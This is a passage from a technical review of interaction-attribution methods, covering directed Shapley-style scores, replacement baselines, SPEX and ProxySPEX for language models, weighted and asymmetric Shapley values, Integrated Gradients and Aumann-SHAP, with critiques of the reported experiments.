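$$\phi(j \to i) = B(i,j) - a(j).$$

The first term, B(i, j), is the Banzhaf interaction index of the logarithmic game, so it is symmetric. The direction can only come from the other term. The value a(j) is how much j's contribution changes when a second group of words joins a first, averaged over all pairs of groups that don't overlap or contain j. The word i has no special role in this calculation.

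Subtracting the two directions gives

$$\phi(j \to i) - \phi(i \to j) = a(i) - a(j).$$

The pair's interaction cancels, so the score compares how much each word's contribution grows as the rest of the text is filled in, which isn't specific to how i and j affect each other. Unlike ASIV, this score is truly directed, and unlike Bivariate Shapley, it is 0 for words whose effects add up. But each word has a single value of a, so one ranking of all the words determines the direction between any two.

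If we treat the outputs of the three-feature game as changes in log-probability, a is 0.45 for features 1 and 2 and 0.3 for feature 3. B(1, 2) is also 0.45, so the directed scores between features 1 and 2 are both 0. These scores show no imbalance, although feature 1 alone has an effect of 0.5 and feature 2 alone has none. With only two features, the method gives no score, because calculating a requires two nonempty groups besides the word being scored.

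### What the replacement words contribute

The experiments in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* test a correction to the baseline that Lu derives from this directed score, not the score itself. The correction addresses the fact that a replacement word can carry sentiment of its own. To measure what "plot" adds to "is fun but", the method compares sentences with and without "plot", using a language model to fill the gaps. BERT gives "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative, and "practice is fun but brief" 0.51. "Plot" therefore appears to lower the probability by 0.48, mainly because "practice" replaced it.

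Lu's correction gives less weight to replacements that are informative by themselves. It runs the classifier on the replacement word alone and calculates the entropy of the prediction, scaled so that 1 means complete uncertainty and 0 means certainty. It then multiplies the output without the original word by this number before subtracting it. The table shows the fall in BERT's probability after replacing the top 20% of words, averaged over five runs:

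| Baseline | SST-2 (sentiment) | SNIPS (user intent) | 20Newsgroup (topic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.388 | 0.244 | 0.471 |
| Conditional | 0.352 | 0.232 | 0.530 |
| Random, weighted | 0.553 | 0.332 | 0.701 |
| Conditional, weighted | 0.464 | 0.310 | 0.595 |

The weighting improved both baselines on all three tasks by far more than the variation between runs. However, the weights shrink the subtracted output without any later rescaling, so the scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction. This makes them more useful for ranking than for dividing credit.

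Without weighting, neither baseline is consistently better. Lu and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2023. Random replacement worked best on the short SST-2 reviews, while replacement by a language model usually worked best on Yelp-2. They suggest that random words fit well enough into a short sentence but make a long review incoherent. For example, when three words were removed from "the cast is uniformly excellent and relaxed", random replacement produced "the movie is uniformly excellent and predictable".

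The later paper also compared its rankings with human judgement. An NLP researcher ranked the words of 83 SST-2 reviews by importance. The average rank correlation between these rankings and plain Shapley values was only 0.10 for the random baseline, and 0.23 with weighting. GPT-4's rankings agreed well with the researcher's, at 0.71. But when Lu ran the same replacement tests on the human and GPT-4 rankings, they did no better than the computed ones. A reader's sense of which word is dominant is therefore a poor guide to which word dominates BERT's prediction, and the directions in the 2023 paper are based on that kind of intuition.

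### Interaction scores for large language models

ASIV needs scores for every pair, which is hopeless for a prompt with hundreds of words. Methods for large language models look for a small number of important interactions instead. *SPEX*, which can handle about 1,000 inputs, approximates the game with a sparse Fourier transform. For a set T of words, the Fourier coefficient is

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N}(-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,v(S).$$

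SPEX assumes that most of these coefficients are close to 0. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to mask, so that it can decode the large coefficients from the model's outputs, much like decoding a message from a noisy channel.

In one SPEX example, "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", which is odd for two negative words. SPEX assigns the effect to the pair. Its coefficient can't show which of the two words matters more, because it belongs to an unordered set of words. For a pair, the coefficient is a quarter of the Banzhaf interaction index.

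The weakness of SPEX is that it needs about 20,000 model runs for an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) reduced this number roughly tenfold. The method masks random subsets of the input, trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's output from the mask, and extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep almost all of the accuracy.

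The tests cover much longer texts than the ASIV experiments. Butler and colleagues used film reviews of 256 to 512 words with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and question-answering tasks with 8-billion-parameter Llama models. For generated answers, the game's output is how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the masked text. Both papers measure faithfulness and run a removal test, and one adds a comparison with human annotations:

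- Faithfulness is how well the coefficients predict the model's output on new random masks. SPEX improved on single-feature methods by up to 20%, and ProxySPEX improved on a sparse linear model by about 15% to 25%.
- In the removal test, the method predicts which words would change the output most if removed together, and the researchers then remove them. ProxySPEX found more influential words than the linear model on all four of its datasets.
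- *SPEX* also checks whether the strongest interactions in a question-answering task contain the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer, and reports that they align. ProxySPEX's paper replaces this check with case studies on training images and on attention heads inside a Llama model.

The removal test is a better use of interaction scores than PageRank, because it combines single-word and group terms to predict the effect of removal. But none of these tests measures which member of a group dominates.

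The coefficients could still help to answer that question. Together they form an approximate copy of the game, which can be used to calculate standalone effects, in-context effects or Bivariate Shapley scores without running the language model again. But the copy may be least accurate on nearly complete texts, where accuracy matters most. A random mask of a 300-word review keeps about 150 words, while an in-context effect compares the full review with a version that lacks one word. A good fit on random masks is therefore only weak evidence of a good fit on nearly complete texts. The removal test provides some further evidence, since it starts from the full text.

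Butler and colleagues also report that the important interactions are hierarchical. In 20 samples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, when a group of inputs had one of the largest coefficients, over 80% of the groups made by leaving out one member did too. The Fourier transform can produce this pattern by itself, so we can't infer from it that the words in a strong pair usually have effects of their own that would make dominance easy to read. For example, if the output is 1 only when three particular words are all present, the three words, their three pairs and the triple all have coefficients of the same size, although no word or pair has any effect alone.

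Software for these methods is now widely available. The Python package *shapiq* computes and plots interactions of any order for language models. The newer tree-based estimator by Thies and colleagues also produces Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, which are symmetric. Among the 2026 methods, the one by Baniecki and colleagues does report directions for a language model, but only for a few prompts.

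## Can an interaction be divided unequally between its features?

Any linear rule that uses only the game v and treats interchangeable features alike must divide a pure interaction term equally. Swapping the Shapley value for another such rule doesn't help. *ESENSC* (2026), for example, proposes a faster alternative to SHAP that differs from it only on terms with three or more members. (The difference contains the factor 1 − t/2, where t is the number of members, and this is 0 for pairs.)

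A linear rule therefore needs information from outside v to divide a term unequally. That information is either an analyst's beliefs about the features or the model's outputs between the baseline and the input.

### Weights and orders

Shapley himself proposed a weighted version of his value, which Kalai and Samet later developed. Each feature i has a positive weight wᵢ, and the members of each group share its term in proportion to their weights:

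$$\phi^w_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}\,m(S).$$

Averaging over feature orders with unequal probabilities gives the same scores. The last feature is drawn with probability proportional to its weight, then the second-to-last is drawn the same way from the remaining features, and so on. A heavy feature tends to enter late, when its partners are already present, so it gets a larger share of the interactions. Kalai and Samet also allow ranked classes of features, where only a group's highest-ranked members share its term.

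Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, choose the orders directly. Any probability distribution over orders gives scores that satisfy efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom. To include causal knowledge, they keep only the orders that put known causes before their effects (the distal approach) or only those that put effects first (the proximate approach).

Here is how these rules divide a pure interaction term of 1 among three features:

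| Rule | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal division | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weights 2, 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A before B and C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A, then B, then C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C before A | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If A causes B and C, the distal approach gives A none of the interaction. This looks odd for a method meant to favour root-cause explanations. This allocation makes more sense for overlapping features, whose interaction is negative. Suppose A completely determines B, and with a conditional baseline the output rises by 0.8 whether we know A, B or both. The interaction is −0.8. Equal division gives each feature 0.4, while putting A first gives A the full 0.8 and assigns the whole interaction to B, leaving B with 0. Frye and colleagues use this kind of case to argue against the symmetry axiom.

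They also write that putting causes first gives the causes scores at least as large as their ordinary Shapley values, but this isn't always true. If a label is 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is true, neither feature predicts the label alone, so the feature that goes first gets 0 instead of half the credit.

### What a causal order changes

In their main experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from 12 census features whether a person earns over $50,000. They used only the orders that put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which are one in 495 of all possible orders. Averaged over the dataset, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, at roughly 3% of the model's accuracy.

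The experiment used a conditional baseline, so knowing a person's sex also tells us something about their marital status, occupation and working hours. When sex goes first, it gets all the credit for this overlap. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model relies directly on sex more than on anything else.

The reverse order answers a different question. In a simulated college-admissions dataset, men and women apply to different departments, and admission depends only on the department and a test score. Frye and colleagues put department before gender, so gender's score measures what it adds once the department is known. The score vanished here, but it didn't in a second dataset where unrecorded referrals favoured men. (The printed formulas seem to have the departments swapped, because the one described as more competitive admits more people. This reverses the two admission rates but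 doesn't affect the logic of the test.)

An order can also create an imbalance that the data don't support. In a third experiment, a network detected epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings with 178 time steps. With the steps in time order, the scores fell about a hundredfold after the first 25. Yet each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of a much longer state, and Frye and colleagues note that no part of a recording is systematically more predictive than another. The early steps scored higher because they came first in the order, and reversing it would presumably have given the higher scores to the last steps.

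So the order needs its own justification. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal relationships would negate the benefit of their method, and say a domain expert should verify them. Software can't supply this knowledge, so *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, requires the user to specify at least a partial causal ordering. For causal Shapley values, a related method, the user must also specify which groups of features have confounders. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that the ordinary Shapley value corresponds to the maximum-entropy distribution over orders, which makes it the natural choice for someone who knows nothing about the order.

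Il Idrissi and colleagues also describe proportional marginal effects, which need no outside information but give up linearity. Their example is a model that adds X₁ and X₂ and ignores X₃, although X₃ is correlated with X₁. The game measures the share of the output's variance that each set of features explains. If the correlation is 0.8, X₃ explains 0.32 alone and nothing once X₁ is known, so X₁ and X₃ have an interaction of −0.32. Dividing this equally gives X₃ a score of 0.16. Proportional marginal effects give X₃ a score of 0, in effect assigning it the whole −0.32. This is sensible for a feature that the model ignores. When explaining a single prediction, however, a marginal baseline would also give X₃ a score of 0, without a new way to divide interactions.

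### Integrated Gradients

The other source of unequal shares is how the model behaves on the way from the baseline to the input. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard build on an older method of this kind, Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced. It moves all the features together along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. At each point, it credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes:

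$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

For x₁²x₂, with both features going from 0 to 1 along the line x₁ = x₂ = t, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂, or 2t². This integrates to 2/3, which is the share x₁ gets. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁², or t², so x₂ gets 1/3. For x₁x₂, both derivatives equal t, so each feature gets 1/2.

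According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019), these scores are Aumann–Shapley values, which extend the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players who each contribute a negligible amount. In effect, each tiny movement of a feature is a separate player.

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients divides credit for any product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, x₁ gets 100/101 and x₂ gets 1/101, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split "intuitively incorrect" because we know how the function works. Their objection to the equal split doesn't show that exponents are the right measure of credit, since x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ is 0 if either feature is at its baseline, whatever the exponents are.

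### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Gradients gives each feature a single total. Integrated Hessians, introduced in *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020), produces pair scores by applying Integrated Gradients to itself, which measures how much feature j contributes to feature i's attribution. For a product of powers in which feature i has exponent mᵢ and the exponents sum to M, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the main effect of feature i as mᵢ²/M² of the output and the full score for features i and j as 2mᵢmⱼ/M² of the output.

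For x₁²x₂ this gives:

| | Main effect | Half of the pair score | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 |
| x₂ | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 |

The totals match Integrated Gradients, but the pair score is still symmetric. All of the imbalance is in the main effects, even though neither feature has any effect alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn criticise assigning part of a pure interaction to main effects, and propose a corrected version that gives all of x₁²x₂ to the pair. The main effects are then 0, and the scores show no imbalance.

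Janizek and colleagues compared two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, classified it as positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network trained from scratch classified it as negative and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". These interactions help explain why only one model got the sentence right, but they don't show whether "not" dominates "bad" or the reverse.

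The method also needs second derivatives, which are 0 almost everywhere in networks built from ReLUs, common units that output the larger of their input and 0. Janizek and colleagues replace these units with a smooth approximation before computing the scores, so the scores describe a slightly altered model.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also propose a method called Sum of Powers, which divides an interaction of three or more features unequally among pairs. For x₁²x₂x₃, the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 3) each get 3/8 and (2, 3) gets 1/4, while Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3. Each pair still gets a single score for both of its features.

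### Cutting a change into steps

Belahcen and Mussard divide each interaction among its members without using derivatives. Their method is designed for counterfactuals, such as showing a rejected loan applicant how each change contributed to reaching an acceptable score. For each group of changed features, the method computes the pure interaction at every stage of the change, with each feature moved only some fraction of the way. It then cuts each feature's change into m equal steps, treats the steps as players, computes their Shapley values, and adds up the values of each feature's steps to get that feature's share.

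Two steps per feature can be ordered in six ways. In the order 1, 2, 1, 2, for example, x₁ moves to 0.5 and the output x₁²x₂ stays at 0. Then x₂ moves to 0.5 and the output rises to 1/8. Next, x₁ moves to 1 and the output rises to 1/2, so x₁'s contribution is 3/8. Finally, x₂ moves to 1 and adds the remaining 1/2.

| Order of the steps | Credit to x₁ in x₁²x₂ | Credit to x₁ in x₁x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
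| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 7/8 | 3/4 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 7/12 | 1/2 |

With m steps per feature, x₁'s share of x₁²x₂ works out to 2/3 − 1/(6m). This is 1/2 with one step, 7/12 with two, and approaches 2/3 as the steps get smaller. For x₁x₂ the share is always 1/2, because every order has a mirror image in which the two features swap credit. (Belahcen and Mussard introduce the supposed fault of equal division with the model x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ + 1. Their own method divides its interaction equally too.)

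For smooth models, Belahcen and Mussard prove that the shares converge to the Aumann–Shapley value of each interaction. Applying Integrated Gradients to each pure interaction separately gives the same division, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn had already described. The step version extends this division to models without useful gradients, such as tree ensembles. The computation it needs for a group of k features is proportional to k(m + 1)ᵏ, which Belahcen and Mussard consider practical for up to about six features.

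They argue that a feature deserves more credit for enabling an interaction early, but the Shapley value credits the step that raises the output, which is the last step needed. Suppose an interaction of 1 appears once x₁ is at least a quarter of the way to its new value and x₂ is at least three quarters of the way. With two steps per feature, x₁, the early enabler, gets only 1/6 and x₂ gets 5/6. As the number of steps grows, x₂'s share approaches 1. Likewise, x₁ gets the larger share of x₁²x₂ because most of its effect comes late in its change.

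### The Aumann-SHAP experiments

The synthetic test uses x₁x₂² + x₃, with every feature going from 0 to 1. Belahcen and Mussard treat shares of 1/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂ as the ground truth, and show that their method approaches these shares as m grows, while equal division stays at 1/2. But this ground truth is the Aumann–Shapley value, so the test confirms that the method converges to its own limit and can't show that equal division is biased.

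Convergence is also slow. The paper reports shares of 0.333 and 0.667 at 50 steps, but the exact values are 0.337 and 0.663. Its stopping rule adds steps until every share changes by less than 0.1 percentage points for, say, three refinements in a row. In this example, the rule would stop at 16 steps, when the shares are still one percentage point from their exact values.

**German Credit.** This dataset describes 1,000 loan applicants. Belahcen and Mussard first look at one applicant in detail, using the lowest score from three different models. Changing four features raises this score by 0.657. Equal division ranks credit history second and loans elsewhere third, and the new method (with m = 5) reverses them:

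| Feature | Equal division | Aumann-SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking account | 0.333 | 0.439 |
| Credit history | 0.177 | 0.093 |
| Loans elsewhere | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Housing | 0.017 | 0.012 |

Part of the shift comes from the interaction between the checking account and credit history. Equal division gives each feature 0.0659, while Aumann-SHAP gives 0.1143 to the account and 0.0176 to credit history. Aumann-SHAP therefore moves 7.4% of the total gain from credit history to the account.

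These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's rule of interpolating between the endpoint outputs for categorical features. Under that rule, if both features are categorical, the interaction at fractions t₁ and t₂ of the change is t₁t₂ times the full term. This has the same form as x₁x₂, so the shares are equal for every model and every m. The paper describes both features as conditions that the counterfactual flips, such as having no checking account. The unequal shares therefore suggest that the calculation gave the model fractional values that no applicant can have, such as one a fifth of the way between having a checking account and not having one.

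A feature's share can also be far larger than the interaction itself. The checking account and loans elsewhere features have an interaction of about −0.0008, which Aumann-SHAP divides into +0.0359 and −0.0366. They have almost no interaction at the endpoints, so these shares come entirely from the model's behaviour between those endpoints.

Belahcen and Mussard then compared the two methods on 138 applicants who had low scores from an XGBoost model and a successful counterfactual. The counterfactuals changed 2.51 features on average. The two methods ordered the features differently for 17 applicants (12.3%). This percentage measures only how often the methods disagree and can't show which one is right, though Belahcen and Mussard call it a measure of faithfulness.

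**UCI Heart Disease.** The medical example uses an XGBoost model trained on data from 303 patients, and compares one healthy patient with one who has heart disease. Cholesterol goes from 240 to 258, maximum heart rate from 171 to 157, and ST depression (a measurement from an exercise electrocardiogram) from 0.9 to 2.6. The three features have a pure interaction of 0.0103:

| Feature | Equal division | Aumann-SHAP |
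| --- | --- | --- |
| Cholesterol | +0.0034 | −0.0044 |
| Maximum heart rate | +0.0034 | +0.0069 |
| ST depression | +0.0034 | +0.0077 |

Belahcen and Mussard conclude that equal division gets cholesterol's sign wrong and could mislead doctors. But a pure interaction term is 0 whenever any of its features is at its baseline, so returning cholesterol to its baseline of 240 would remove the whole +0.0103. The positive sign is therefore the useful one for someone who wants to know how undoing the change in cholesterol would affect this interaction. The negative share must come from points where the features have moved only part of the way from their baselines.

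The example is also weak evidence because it covers one selected pair of patients and a very small term. The paper doesn't report cholesterol's total contribution, which also includes its main effect and pair interactions, and the convergence proof doesn't cover tree ensembles like the one in the example.

The only test that could favour one division over the other turns an MNIST image of a 1 into a 7 by changing 109 pixels in order of their scores. With Aumann-SHAP's order, the model's probability for "7" reaches 0.5 after four pixels, and with equal division after five. Both need six pixels to reach 0.9, and the areas under the curves are 0.8928 and 0.8916 respectively. This is practically a tie, and it comes from a single image pair and scores that both methods estimated by random sampling. The test also changes each pixel completely, so it never uses the intermediate values that distinguish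 the two methods.

### Why the straight line?

The shares depend on the path from baseline to input. If x₂ lags x₁, so that x₁ = t and x₂ = t², applying the Integrated Gradients formula along this curve gives each feature half of x₁²x₂. If x₁ completes its change before x₂ starts, x₂ gets the full amount, as in the ordered division. The ordinary Shapley value averages over such one-at-a-time paths.

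*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends the straight line as the only path that always gives equal credit to features with identical roles and identical values. The curve above does not, because it divides x₁x₂ into 1/3 and 2/3. But *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the condition applies only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. A method can use the straight line in that case and a different path in others. Age and income will hardly ever share both values, so symmetry does not determine how to divide their interaction.

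That paper singles out Integrated Gradients by adding another axiom, affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change. The axiom covers a switch from metres to feet but not other ways to record the same information. Suppose a model computes the value of a square plot of land as the price per square metre times the side length squared, with a baseline of 0 for both inputs. Integrated Gradients attributes 2/3 of the value to the side length. If the dataset stores the plot's area instead, the model multiplies area by price, and each gets half. The prediction is the same, but the split changes because Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from the baseline to the input, and a path that is straight when plotted with side length is curved when plotted with area.

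The points along the path may also be unrealistic. A point halfway between two patients may describe a plausible third patient, but a point halfway between two words usually matches no word and exists only in the model's numerical representation. The shares still depend on the model's output there. Sarpong and Commey list alternative paths that adapt to the model, gradually sharpen a blurred image, or follow a generative model. These may pass through more realistic inputs, but each can divide the same interaction differently, so an analyst has to justify the choice of path, as they would a weight or a causal order.
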